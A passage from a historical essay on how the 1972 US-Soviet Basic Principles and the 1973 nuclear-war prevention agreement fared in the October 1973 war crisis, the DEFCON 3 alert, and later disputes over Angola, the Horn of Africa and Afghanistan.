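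Nixon was proposing roughly what the third Basic Principle called for. Brezhnev had pressed him for something similar at San Clemente in June, and Nixon had put him off. Kissinger still wanted to keep Moscow out of the negotiations, so the one American attempt that week to act on joint responsibility was blocked within the American government.

On 21 October Brezhnev postponed a meeting so that the Politburo could discuss messages from Cairo. Sadat was by then begging for a ceasefire, but the Soviet side took care not to tell Kissinger this. The Soviet and US delegations drafted a text in about four hours, and the Security Council adopted it as Resolution 338 in the early hours of 22 October, New York time. It called for a ceasefire within 12 hours with the armies staying where they were, the implementation of Resolution 242, and negotiations between the parties "under appropriate auspices".

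Brezhnev explained that "auspices" meant that Moscow and Washington would be active participants in the talks. Kissinger offered a smaller role, in the opening phase and "at critical points throughout". The two sides did at least discuss what the word meant, and Kissinger and Gromyko settled on an understanding of it over breakfast the next morning, but they left open who would make the armies stop. Kissinger had agreed with Brezhnev that the Security Council should vote by midnight, but then cabled John Scali, the US ambassador to the UN, to proceed "at a deliberate pace".

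### The leeway Kissinger gave Israel

Before he left Moscow, Kissinger sent Dinitz a top secret cable to make up for a communications breakdown that had delayed his messages to the Israelis for several hours. He wrote that Washington would understand if Israel needed "some additional time for military dispositions", and that it could accept Israel's taking "slightly longer" than the 12 hours in the resolution.

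Kissinger went further in person when he stopped in Tel Aviv on 22 October. Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, resented a ceasefire that the superpowers had arranged without her. He told her there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her forces moved during the night while he was flying home. In the transcript excerpt published by the National Security Archive, he says nothing can happen in Washington until noon the next day. When Meir says, "If they don't stop, we won't," he replies, "Even if they do".

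David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, then told Kissinger that the army had not managed to "finish" the Egyptian Third Army, which held the southern part of the canal's east bank, and that it could do so in two or three days. Kissinger asked about details and gave no warning. He later wrote that he had "a sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis.

The ceasefire took effect that evening, some 20 minutes late. Burr thinks it is unclear which side broke it first, but overnight Israel pushed large quantities of equipment across the canal to surround the Third Army. On 23 October Meir told the American ambassador that her troops had orders to fight on "until and unless the Egyptians stop".

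Kissinger had also told Meir that American strategy was to "keep the Arabs down and the Russians down", which is plainly what the Basic Principles call an effort to obtain unilateral advantage. But he did not want the Third Army destroyed, because he was already presenting the United States as the only power that could help Egypt, and a ruined or overthrown Sadat would have been no use to him. By the evening of 23 October he was shouting at Dinitz to stop the advance.

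### Two days of protests

Brezhnev protested quickly and through several channels. At 10:40 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, a Soviet diplomat read Kissinger a message over the telephone, the first that Brezhnev had addressed directly to him. In it, Brezhnev accused Israel of "flagrant deceit" and said he was confident that the Americans would bring the Israelis to order. Kremlin insiders later recalled that Brezhnev suspected Kissinger of making a deal in Tel Aviv, a suspicion that was close to the truth.

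At 12:36 p.m. the White House received a message from Brezhnev over the hotline, the direct link between the two capitals. Brezhnev appealed to the understanding reached in Moscow two days earlier and to the two powers' role as its guarantors (Brezhnev, 1973, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m. that, as he understood it, the Egyptians had violated the ceasefire, but that he would insist that Israel respect the ceasefire. He also asked Brezhnev to speak to the Egyptians.

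That afternoon the Council passed Resolution 339, which told the armies to return to their positions of the day before and provided for UN observers. At 4:35 p.m. Kissinger described the trouble to his staff as a "little flap" and did not mention the hotline messages. He also credited détente for the calm, saying that "without the close relationship with the Soviet Union, this thing could have easily escalated".

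The fighting went on. On the morning of 24 October Dobrynin read Kissinger another angry letter, and at 1 p.m. Nixon replied that he had warned Israel of a "severe deterioration" in relations if it continued its offensive. He passed on Israel's assurances that its army had not advanced since seven that morning. Cline, at the State Department, reported to Kissinger the same day that the Israelis had "no real interest" in halting. Sadat, whose army was running out of supplies, publicly asked both superpowers to send troops or observers.

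### Brezhnev's letter

Brezhnev took up Sadat's request in a letter that the White House recorded receiving at 10 p.m. on 24 October. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), he wrote that Israeli forces had fought their way into the city of Suez and were "brazenly challenging" the United States and the Soviet Union. He proposed that the two countries urgently send military contingents to Egypt together. If Nixon could not agree, he wrote, Moscow would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

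Brezhnev wrote only that he might have to consider taking steps, which he did not specify. But the sentence followed a proposal to send troops, so any American official would have read it as a warning that Soviet troops might come alone. He also wanted an "immediate and clear reply". Kissinger later called the letter one of the most serious challenges a Soviet leader had ever made to an American president, and Nixon compared the moment to the Cuban missile crisis.

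Brezhnev named neither accord. He relied on the Security Council's decisions of 22 and 23 October and on "an understanding with you which we value highly—that is to act jointly". He seems to have meant the one he had reached with Kissinger in Moscow three days earlier. The Americans did not accept his version of it. On 23 October Nixon had told Sadat that Washington had guaranteed only its own efforts towards a settlement, whereas Brezhnev believed, or at least wrote, that both powers had guaranteed the ceasefire. Two governments that disagreed this much about a conversation held that week were unlikely to agree on what the general phrases of 1972 meant.

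One can only guess why Brezhnev did not cite the accords. The third of the Basic Principles, which refers to a "special responsibility", would have supported his argument. The Security Council's decisions probably supported it better, because they were new, specified the positions to which the armies should return, and applied to Israel, which was not a party to the accords.

### The night meeting without Nixon

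At 10:20 p.m. Kissinger telephoned Haig, the White House chief of staff. They agreed that Moscow was exploiting the president's weakness. Four days earlier Nixon had forced out the Watergate prosecutor, and the attorney general and his deputy had left office too. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger said. He added that the Soviets saw "a cripple facing impeachment" and had no reason to hold back.

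Soon afterwards Kissinger, Haig, Schlesinger, Moorer, William Colby of the CIA and Brent Scowcroft met in the White House Situation Room. Nixon was not there, and the country had no vice president, since Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks before. Shortly before midnight the group decided to put American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels and higher than most units kept in peacetime. The group also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and sent more aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

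Accounts differ on whether Nixon ordered the alert. He wrote in his memoirs that Haig told him about the letter, that he told Haig and Kissinger to meet, and that he wanted action, "even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014) follows this account. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) describes him as indisposed and attributes the decision to his aides. The National Security Archive likewise says that Schlesinger and Kissinger ordered the alert. Kissinger wrote in *Years of Upheaval* that he asked Haig whether to wake the president and that Haig said no. Nixon may well have told Haig to hold a meeting, but the evidence that he chose an alert that night is his own later account.

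The officials' reasons are clearer. Kissinger wrote that they had to reject Brezhnev's proposal "in a manner that shocked the Soviets" into giving up any unilateral move. American intelligence had seen the Soviet airlift to the Arabs slow down, which might have freed aircraft to carry troops, and Kissinger had been worrying about Soviet airborne divisions since 12 October.

After the CIA declassified its wartime briefings for Nixon, JTA reported another explanation for the alert. The historian Tim Naftali found in the briefings that American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship that seemed to be carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt, and he concluded that this had prompted the alert. The ship may have added to the alarm, but when Kissinger and Haig talked at 10:20 p.m., they discussed Brezhnev's letter, Watergate and the arrival of Soviet soldiers. Kissinger also gives the letter as the cause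 in his memoirs.

### Which commitments the leaders cited

The White House wrote to Sadat before it answered Brezhnev. The source notes in the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* show that the message left at 11:55 p.m. and that Kissinger hoped it would persuade Cairo to withdraw its invitation to Soviet troops. Nixon's answer to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. on 25 October.

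Kissinger and his colleagues wrote that answer, and he later printed it in his memoirs. It is the only message of the week in which either government cited the accords by name to hold the other to them. In it, the United States agreed that the understanding to act jointly was valuable, rejected the joint contingents, and offered instead to add some American and Soviet personnel to the UN's observers. It then warned that it could not accept unilateral action, which would violate the principles signed in Moscow in 1972 and Article II of the 1973 Agreement.

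| Message | Washington time | Commitments it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev to Nixon, hotline | 23 October, 12:36 p.m. | The Moscow understanding; the two powers as guarantors |
| Brezhnev to Nixon, letter | 24 October, 10 p.m. | Security Council decisions; an "understanding" to act jointly |
| Nixon to Brezhnev | 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | The leaders' understandings; the Basic Principles; Article II of the 1973 Agreement |
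| Brezhnev to Nixon | 25 October, after Kissinger's press conference | Security Council decisions; the agreement reached with Kissinger in Moscow |

Nixon's staff were citing the accords against Moscow, as he had always meant to do. It is less certain that they read Article II correctly. The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) renounces threats as well as force, though only conditionally. Soviet troops in Egypt might well have ended up fighting Israelis, and Brezhnev had come close to threatening it. Moscow could reply that Egypt had invited the troops, that they would be enforcing a Security Council decision, and that Article VI protected Soviet obligations to Cairo. But the Council had asked for observers and had not authorised anyone to send an army.

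The message citing Article II came about six hours after the worldwide alert. By the time Soviet leaders read it, the alert had already given them far stronger evidence of how Washington regarded unilateral action, so it is hard to argue that the citation changed their minds.

### Was the consultation clause followed?

The 1973 agreement required the two sides to consult once there appeared to be a risk of nuclear conflict. Officials who raise the readiness of their nuclear forces can hardly claim to see no such risk, so the duty applied to the United States by the time it ordered the alert.

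Washington did not consult Moscow about the alert. By his own account, Kissinger phoned Dobrynin soon after the letter came to warn him against any Soviet move before the White House replied, but did not mention American forces. Dobrynin first heard of the alert on the radio. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) told his government that stations were reporting it, from Pentagon sources, before Scowcroft called him. The United States had not consulted its allies either, and their ambassadors at NATO headquarters complained to the American representative, Donald Rumsfeld, that they had received no advance notice.

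Kissinger had a defence, since the two governments had exchanged messages on every day of the crisis and Article IV did not require consultation before an alert. On that reading he complied, because he spoke to Dobrynin at once and replied to Brezhnev within eight hours. The defence's weakness is that he wanted the alert to come as a shock. Telephoning to explain it beforehand would have been real consultation, but would have removed much of the effect.

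Brezhnev has a better claim to have followed Article IV, though he never mentioned it. He wrote before acting, proposed a joint measure and asked for an answer. Kissinger had told the Chinese in May that the agreement would oblige Moscow to do more or less this. The Americans understandably took the letter for an ultimatum, because it included a threat. Article IV does not explain how to tell an urgent consultation from an ultimatum, and on the night of 24 October Brezhnev's letter could be read as both.

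### Moscow's answer

The idea of using Article IV was Dobrynin's. On 25 October he advised his government to criticise the White House for fanning a nuclear "psychosis" and to ask Nixon, under that article, for the reasons for the alert. He wanted Moscow to ask publicly, perhaps through its representative on the Security Council, and he drafted a sentence for the purpose. He believed that the administration was trying to distract attention from Israel's conduct and from Watergate, and that it would later claim its firmness had stopped a Soviet intervention. His purpose was therefore largely propaganda, but it was still a sensible use of the clause, because an official request would have obliged Washington either to explain the alert or to refuse in public.

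He also recommended that Moscow accept the proposal for joint observers and say that its offer of troops had never been a threat to the United States. He suggested that Soviet forces could still serve in Egypt if the Security Council created a UN force and invited them. He guessed correctly that the Americans would try to limit any such force to smaller countries.

His government took the advice on observers and dropped the rest. Dobrynin delivered Brezhnev's reply that afternoon, just after Kissinger had given a press conference about the administration's firm stand. Brezhnev wrote that Moscow had already sent 70 people to Cairo to monitor the ceasefire and would work with American observers. He disputed the claim that Israel had stopped firing, since its aircraft had been bombing Ismailia when Nixon's letter arrived. He did not mention the alert, Article IV or Soviet troops. Kissinger was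 plainly pleased and said he had hoped for such a reaction but had not been completely sure of it.

The Security Council passed a third resolution the same day. According to a TASS dispatch in a CIA (1973) file, eight non-aligned countries sponsored the resolution, which demanded a full ceasefire and a return to the positions of 22 October. It also set up an emergency force that excluded the Council's permanent members. This gave Sadat a foreign presence between the armies, but without American or Soviet soldiers.

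The leaders returned to the alert on the night of 26 October. Brezhnev sent a hotline message that, by Kissinger's account, began to arrive shortly after nine, and the Situation Room logged its receipt at 11:35 p.m. Nixon replied at about one in the morning. His reply, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* (Nixon, 1973), quoted back Brezhnev's sentence about unilateral steps and added that "these are serious words and were taken seriously here in Washington". This was in effect the explanation of the alert that Dobrynin had wanted to demand, given two days late, in private, and with an appeal to the leaders' mutual understandings.

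The Third Army, whose isolation had caused the crisis, was still cut off from food and water after the alert ended. Kissinger pressed the Israelis hard to let supplies through, and they agreed to a convoy. Egyptian and Israeli officers began talks on 28 October at a kilometre marker on the road from Cairo to Suez.

### What the Soviet leaders intended

Historians using recently released Soviet papers disagree about what Brezhnev was doing. According to Mosaic, the documents show that he hoped to exploit Watergate to secure an Arab victory. Kissinger and Haig thought much the same on the night of the alert. Radchenko (2018), in *Brezhnev and Nixon*, concludes that the evidence points to "bad crisis management" rather than an attempt to undermine American influence.

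The fullest account from inside the Kremlin is by Israelyan, who was not a member of the Politburo but attended its meetings during the war and took notes. By his account, the leaders had no plan to send troops to Egypt, and the sentence about unilateral steps was added to the letter late in the drafting. Lebow and Stein treat that sentence as a bluff meant to make Nixon restrain Israel. Israelyan remembers that the alert baffled the Politburo when it met on 25 October. Some members, led by the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to mobilise forces in response. Kosygin and Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, spoke against risking a war with the United States over Egypt and Syria. Brezhnev proposed not responding to the alert and letting Nixon calm down.

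This fits Moscow's behaviour, since it ignored the alert in its reply and sent no troops. It also fits the timing, because by 24 October an Arab victory was no longer possible and Brezhnev was trying to save the Third Army from surrender. The account still calls for caution, because Israelyan published his book two decades later, when Soviet diplomats had reason to present their side as prudent. The Politburo's discussion after the alert also doesn't show what it would have done without one. If Israel had gone on to destroy the Third Army and Washington had sent only a polite refusal, those who wanted to mobilise might have had a stronger case.

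Kissinger claimed that the alert had worked, but within the same few hours Sadat gave up his request for superpower troops in favour of an international force, American pressure on Israel was growing, and the fighting was dying down. Any of these would have made a Soviet expedition less necessary. Only the people in the room with Brezhnev could have said which mattered most, and their recollections suggest that the Soviet leadership had little intention of sending troops.

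### The same week at sea

On 19 October the Washington Special Actions Group (1973), the crisis committee that Kissinger chaired, had agreed to move an American nuclear submarine into the Mediterranean. The Soviet squadron there had a little over 50 ships when the war began and more than 90 by the end of the month, including over 20 submarines. The US Sixth Fleet grew to about 60 ships, three of them aircraft carriers. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the chief of naval operations, wrote in his memoir *On Watch* (1976) that he doubted whether major American naval units had been in a tenser situation since the Second World War. Soviet ships armed with anti-ship missiles followed the carriers closely enough to fire on them with almost no warning, and for some days after the alert they practised attacks using the carriers as targets.

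These ships were operating under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, four days before the Basic Principles. According to the State Department's historians, negotiators had finished it before the leaders met. For years before the agreement, American and Soviet ships had shouldered each other aside and pointed guns at each other, aircraft had buzzed ships' decks, and several ships had collided.

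The agreement sets rules for the crews and pilots themselves. Ships must stay well clear of each other, and a ship shadowing another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights onto its bridge. Pilots may not stage mock attacks on ships. Each side broadcasts a warning, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger shipping. Complaints go through the naval attachés, so officers deal with other officers, and delegations from the two navies meet every year to review the incidents. At the first review, in May 1973, the delegations added a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

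A captain could tell from this text whether he was complying, and so could the captain of the other ship, who could photograph him. No comparable test existed for "restraint" or "unilateral advantage", and nobody in Washington could have given Moscow evidence that a consultation had not been urgent enough. The annual meeting also mattered, because it set a date by which someone would have to answer a complaint about a Soviet destroyer. The 1973 Agreement provided no occasion for discussing its breach, and Dobrynin had to suggest improvising one at the Security Council.

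The naval agreement set no limit on the number of ships, so neither side broke it by filling the eastern Mediterranean with them. It did not cover alert levels, and its rules did little to regulate submerged submarines, which were among the most dangerous vessels there. Its ban on aiming weapons was hard to apply to missile ships that could fire without visibly pointing anything. Soviet captains tracked the carriers as targets throughout the standoff, and much of what they did was probably within the rules.

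American and Soviet ships did not fire on each other or have a serious collision during the crisis. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, because dangerous manoeuvres of the kind that were common in the 1960s would have been much more alarming in late October 1973. But both navies also had strict orders against starting a war, and their commanders were experienced. The two fleets had also shadowed each other through the 1967 war without any agreement and without exchanging fire.

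## Who broke the pledges, and how they lost their force, 1973–1981

During the war, Kissinger gave the first public judgments of Soviet conduct while he was trying to arrange a ceasefire and protect détente. In a speech on 8 October 1973, two days after the Arab attack, he said that détente could not survive irresponsibility in any area, including the Middle East. Four days later a reporter asked him whether Moscow's appeals to other Arab states were irresponsible. According to the transcript hosted by the Jewish Virtual Library, Kissinger answered that neither the message to Algeria's president nor the Soviet airlift was helpful, but that Moscow had not yet reached the point of irresponsibility. He thought Soviet behaviour was "less provocative, less incendiary" than in the 1967 war. He first called the airlift "moderate", then "fairly substantial". Senator Jackson criticised him for calling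 it moderate, according to the National Security Archive's *New Kissinger Telcons Shed Light on U.S. Policy during the War*.

At the same news conference, just after excusing Moscow's silence about the coming attack, Kissinger said that if either power knew of imminent military operations in an explosive region, the signed principles "required" that both have a chance to calm the situation. Neither accord states this rule, though one can derive it from their general clauses on preventing conflicts. By this rule Moscow had broken its word, as Kissinger privately believed, but in public he treated the question as hypothetical and said it was too early to judge.

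Kissinger was firmer after the alert. JTA's *Kissinger U.S. Does Not Consider Itself in Confrontation with USSR* reports that on 25 October he ruled out a joint US–Soviet force and said Washington was even more opposed to unilateral intervention, "particularly" by a nuclear power. He warned that the United States would resist attempts to exploit détente, but denied that the two countries were in a confrontation. The next day Nixon told reporters that détente had helped prevent a major conflict, and that the crisis had been the most difficult since Cuba in 1962. TIME took the comparison with Cuba as a near-admission that something had gone wrong with his policy.

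### Did Moscow exploit the accords?

Jackson and other critics of détente thought that Moscow had broken its pledges. Kohler, Gouré and Harvey made the case at book length in *The Soviet Union and the October 1973 Middle East war* (1974). Foy Kohler had been the US ambassador in Moscow in the 1960s. The critics' best evidence is that Moscow kept silent about the date of the attack, appealed to other Arab governments and began its airlift early. *Russian Roulette*, a New Republic commentary written during the war, said the appeals to Arab states "plainly violate" Brezhnev's pledges.

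Ginor and Remez, the historians who regard Sadat's expulsion of Soviet advisers as a deception, go much further and argue that the Kremlin "aggressively encouraged and enabled" Egypt to challenge Israel, according to the summary of their book in Middle East Quarterly's *The Soviet-Israeli War, 1967-1973* (2018). If so, Moscow was already breaking the Basic Principles when it signed them. But Soviet leaders advised Sadat against war, and Brezhnev kept warning Nixon that one was coming, which a government plotting a surprise attack would be unlikely to do.

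Showing that Moscow exploited the accords also requires showing that they helped it do something it could not otherwise have done. Critics suspected that détente had lulled Washington, and American analysts did misread the signs before the October 1973 war, but mainly because they trusted Israeli intelligence. Becker's RAND Corporation study, *The Superpowers in the Arab-Israeli Conflict, 1970-1973* (1973), found that both powers behaved in October much as they had in earlier crises since 1967. This weakens the charge of exploitation, but it also suggests that the accords had not brought the better conduct they promised. A more recent article, *The Russians are coming, the Russians are coming* (2013), concludes that there was no real Soviet threat behind the alert and that Moscow wanted to preserve détente.

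Moscow did not gain much either. By spring 1976 Sadat had cancelled his treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union and was relying on Washington. The critics' fairest charge is that Soviet leaders disregarded the pledges when an ally's interests were at stake, most plainly when they tried to bring Jordan into the war.

### Did both sides seek unilateral advantage?

Garthoff argues in *Détente and Confrontation* that the United States sought unilateral advantage in the October 1973 war, and that Americans applied the second principle, which opposed such efforts, only to the Soviets. American records support him. The Nixon Foundation lists reducing the Soviet role in the Middle East among Washington's aims in the war. Kissinger gave the Israelis extra time after a ceasefire he had just negotiated with Brezhnev. By the end of October, according to the National Security Archive, he was convinced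 that the war had put the United States in a "central position" in the region and that the Soviets had been "defeated".

Kissinger then acted on this view. The two powers jointly chaired a peace conference that opened in Geneva in December 1973 and adjourned after two days. Kissinger negotiated the 1974 troop withdrawals without the Soviets, by flying between Middle Eastern capitals. He had reached an understanding with Brezhnev in Moscow that both powers would take an active part in the talks, but it had very little effect.

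Kissinger (1982) defends this policy in *The Detente Dilemma*, an excerpt from his memoirs. He writes that détente rested on "twin pillars", resistance to Soviet expansion and willingness to negotiate on concrete issues, and that the administration never imagined that signing agreements had ended the rivalry. The policy is coherent but hard to reconcile with the second principle. If the United States was allowed to resist Soviet influence in Egypt, Soviet officials could ask why they were not allowed to defend it.

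Garthoff's critics reply more convincingly that the two governments acted differently. The United States did not help plan or conceal the attack that started the war, and it did not urge neutral countries to join in. Israel had been attacked, though on territory it had occupied since 1967. Garthoff is right that both powers sought advantage, but Moscow behaved worse in the first week, and Washington did most to undermine the ceasefire.

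### Were the texts too vague to break?

George argues that the two governments had never agreed on what conduct the texts prohibited, which follows from his view that the Basic Principles were partly a pseudo-agreement. At his news conference, for example, Kissinger had to supply a rule about advance warning that the negotiators had not written.

A vague clause can still clearly forbid some acts, and the Soviet appeal to Jordan was a breach on almost any reading. Vagueness did more harm after the war than during it. Nobody had the job of deciding whether there had been a breach, and the two governments did not work out together what the accords should have required of them in October. Nixon and Kissinger had little reason to start that discussion, because an honest review would also have raised questions about American conduct, and a finding against Moscow would have strengthened Jackson.

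### Did they help at all?

Nixon and Kissinger, who needed it to be true, said so most clearly. Kissinger's comparison with 1967 is their best evidence. They could add that the accords gave each government agreed language for telling the other what it must not do, and gave both a reason to keep talking.

The evidence for this is limited. Kissinger and Dobrynin would have kept talking anyway, American officials quoted the accords to Brezhnev only after ordering the alert, and Moscow ignored Dobrynin's advice to invoke the consultation clause.

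A slightly stronger argument is that détente as a whole gave both leaders something to lose. Brezhnev had staked his reputation on better relations, and he chose not to answer the alert. But he also wanted trade, credits and an arms treaty, and we can't tell how much a pledge of restraint added to those incentives. Even the trade was in doubt. In *Russian Roulette*, The New Republic reported a theory that Soviet hardliners had gained ground in October because Congress seemed likely to refuse the trade and credit concessions, which made the reconciliation with Nixon look short-lived.

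### Reaffirming the pledges, 1974

Eight months after the alert, which had tested the two accords, Nixon went to Moscow for his last summit. The United Nations' *Joint US-Soviet Communique* (1974) mostly does not mention that test. In it, the two governments noted the "fundamental importance" of the Basic Principles and the 1973 Agreement, promised to act in strict conformity with "the spirit and the letter" of their agreements, and said they wanted to make the improvement in relations "irreversible". The passage on the Middle East calls for the Geneva conference to resume as soon as possible and does not refer to the alert.

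The same communiqué shows that when the two countries meant an agreement to work, they set up a joint body to deal with questions about carrying it out. They had created the Standing Consultative Commission alongside the ABM Treaty to do this for the arms accords, and by 1974 it had drafted two protocols on how each side should dismantle or replace weapons and notify the other. The Basic Principles had no such commission. The communiqué uses their most famous phrase in a different setting, the talks on troop cuts in Central Europe, which the two governments hoped would prevent "unilateral military advantages". Negotiators in those talks could at least count troops and tanks.

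In his memoir, Kissinger recalls a mood of "anguish and premonition" at the summit. He quarrelled with Haig over whose Kremlin suite would be closer to Nixon's, and compares this to fighting over seats at the captain's table on the *Titanic*. The Soviet leaders doubted that Nixon would survive in office, and he resigned five weeks later.

By the time his successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November, the emphasis had shifted to arms control. In their communiqué, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), the two sides call their agreements on preventing nuclear war and limiting strategic arms "a good beginning". The communiqué does not name the Basic Principles, although it refers to "fundamental joint decisions" and repeats the formula of peaceful coexistence and equal security. The meeting produced a framework for a second SALT treaty with equal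 ceilings on both sides' missiles and bombers.

### Overselling and the reaction at home

Nixon told Congress in 1972 that the Soviet Union had committed itself to restraint and disavowed spheres of influence. In June 1973 Kissinger told reporters that the two powers had "travelled on this road in the last year" and had therefore decided to turn some of the principles into a formal agreement and extend them, according to a transcript from CVCE (2003), a European research archive. A draft of that month's summit communiqué, in the Ford Library's *China Exchanges* (1973), refers to the "scrupulous" implementation of each of the Basic Principles.

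These claims gave critics a standard to use against the administration. The Soviet airlift to Egypt, which would otherwise have looked like ordinary Cold War behaviour, now looked like a broken promise, and the president who had vouched for that promise looked either naive or dishonest. A British critic writing in The Spectator in 1974 used the clause on non-interference in the same way. Brezhnev had congratulated the leader of the French Communist Party on its election results, and Soviet party delegations had visited France and Luxembourg to study the local parties. The critic asked whether this was interference and, if it was not, what Western leaders had accepted. He concluded that there was no détente.

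Kissinger began to lower expectations of détente in September 1974, in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Department of State (1974) published it as "Detente With the Soviet Union: The Reality of Competition and the Imperative of Cooperation", whereas in 1972 the administration had put cooperation first. In December Kissinger warned Congress that a divisive debate over the Vladivostok agreement would convince Moscow that détente faced insuperable difficulties in the United States. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought*, this was the first time an administration official had linked détente at home so closely to the agreement's fate.

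In his memoir, Kissinger blames the reaction on other things, saying that Vietnam had made Americans recoil from foreign involvement, Watergate had weakened the presidency, and conservatives who hated communists had joined liberals who hated Nixon. Jackson united them over Soviet emigration. Kissinger says that quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from 400 in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973, and that Moscow had promised 45,000. Jackson asked for 100,000 emigrants of all nationalities and proposed an amendment that made normal trade terms depend on freer emigration. Congress passed it at the end of 1974, Moscow renounced the 1972 trade agreement in January 1975, and emigration that year fell to less than 40 per cent of the 1973 level.

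Much of this account is right, but Kissinger is a poor witness on the overselling because he took part in it. Watergate and overselling are also compatible explanations. Watergate would have weakened any policy of Nixon's, but the publicity given to this one allowed opponents to say that Moscow had cheated.

The Helsinki conference of 1975 made things worse for Ford. The Reagan Library study reports that the American public reacted strongly against his meeting with Brezhnev there, and that this weakened him politically. Ronald Reagan then challenged him for the Republican nomination and attacked détente throughout the campaign. On 1 March 1976, shortly before the Florida primary, Ford told an interviewer that he no longer used the word "détente" and preferred to speak of peace through strength. The change was one of vocabulary, since he kept negotiating with Moscow over SALT, but it made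 it hard for him to appeal to the promises made under détente.

### Angola, 1975–1976

By then the Basic Principles had again failed to restrain the two powers. When Portugal gave up its colony in 1975, three armed movements were fighting for control of Angola. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA), and the United States secretly financed the other two. South African troops invaded in October to help the MPLA's rivals. Cuba sent thousands of combat soldiers with Soviet weapons, and by early 1976 the MPLA had won.

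Kissinger complained publicly that Soviet conduct in Angola was incompatible with the principles of 1972. Angola fit the second principle well, since Moscow had gained a friendly government by arming one side in a civil war and supporting an ally's army there. Soviet leaders answered that they were helping a liberation movement, and that peaceful coexistence had always allowed this. Brezhnev told his party's congress in February 1976 that détente did not alter the laws of class struggle. He had said much the same at the dinner for Castro in 1972.

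The American complaint had two weak points. First, Washington had its own clients in the war and had been paying one of them since January 1975, before the Cuban combat units arrived. Second, Piero Gleijeses, who worked in the Cuban archives for *Conflicting Missions* (2002), found that Castro decided to send troops without asking Moscow. The principle covers advantage sought "indirectly", but it does not define how far a superpower is responsible for an ally that acts on its own.

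The complaint also had little force behind it. In December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off covert aid to Angola. Kissinger flew to Moscow in January to discuss SALT while Cuban troops were still fighting there. Brezhnev told reporters who asked about Angola that it was not his country.

Other writers accused Moscow of more breaches. Mushkat, in a Spanish-language essay that a Madrid research centre posted online in 2021, lists Angola, the communist victories in Southeast Asia and Syria's intervention in Lebanon among the Soviet breaches of the summit pledges. He even includes Moscow's criticism of the French and Italian communists for seeking a share of power by peaceful means. A longer list is weaker evidence of any one breach, because the 1972 wording is so general that writers can stretch it to cover almost any Soviet policy they dislike.

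### The Horn of Africa, 1977–1978

In July 1977 Somalia, which the Soviet Union had armed for years, invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia. Moscow tried to mediate, failed, and changed sides. That winter it flew weapons to Ethiopia, and more than 10,000 Cuban troops helped the Ethiopians drive the Somalis out by March 1978.

President Jimmy Carter's advisers disagreed about what this meant. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, saw it as part of a Soviet push towards Middle Eastern oil and wanted a show of force. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, regarded it as a local war and did not want to endanger the SALT talks. Brzezinski later wrote that SALT lay "buried in the sands of the Ogaden". An essay published by the History News Network argues instead that the turning point was October 1973.

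Moscow had a much stronger case under the accords in the Ogaden than in Angola. Ethiopia's government had asked for help against an invasion, and African governments generally supported the existing frontiers. Washington implicitly accepted part of the Soviet case by refusing to arm Somalia while Somali troops were in Ethiopia. Americans objected to the scale of the Soviet operation and to the use of Cuban soldiers for the second time in three years. Those were reasonable worries, but neither accord limited the size of an airlift or the nationality of the troops.

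Carter told graduating naval officers at Annapolis in June 1978 that competition "without restraint and without shared rules" would lead to graver tensions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*. He said Moscow could choose confrontation or cooperation. His warning implied that the two countries no longer had the shared rules Nixon had announced in 1972, or had never had them. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, replied four days later that the speech had a smell of the Cold War.

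### Afghanistan

Carter and Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty in Vienna in June 1979. In late December, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, killed its president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed another communist leader. In a hotline message on 28 December, Carter told Brezhnev that the invasion, undertaken without any discussion with Washington, violated the Basic Principles.

Brezhnev replied the next day that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and he cited the Soviet-Afghan treaty of friendship. In response to the complaint about consultation, he asked whether Washington had consulted him before it concentrated warships near Iran, where militants were holding American diplomats hostage. As in 1973, the two sides argued over the duty to consult, and each accused the other of acting alone.

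Afghanistan was nevertheless the clearest breach of the decade. The Soviet Union used its own army rather than a Cuban or Egyptian intermediary, and the government that had supposedly invited it fell when it arrived. Carter's citation had no immediate effect, and he does not seem to have relied on it. He asked the Senate to put off the SALT II vote, restricted grain sales and organised a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The State Department historians wrote in the Reagan Library study that the invasion "removed all hopes" of a rapprochement. Neither government formally renounced the Basic Principles or the 1973 Agreement, but the two documents stopped mattering.

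### Brezhnev's code of conduct

Reagan said at his first news conference as president, in January 1981, that détente had been a "one-way street" for the Soviet Union. In April, at a Kremlin dinner for Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, Brezhnev proposed another broad pledge, a code of conduct for the great powers towards the countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The great powers would not interfere in those countries' affairs or include them in anyone's sphere of interest. They would also respect their frontiers, their control of their natural resources and the non-aligned status many of them had chosen.

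This was hard to take at face value while tens of thousands of Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, which had been non-aligned. The draft also left out the things Washington cared about most, such as arms deliveries and troops sent by allies. Signing it would not have stopped Washington from complaining about Cuba or Moscow from saying that Kabul had invited the Soviet army. The Reagan administration did not take it up.

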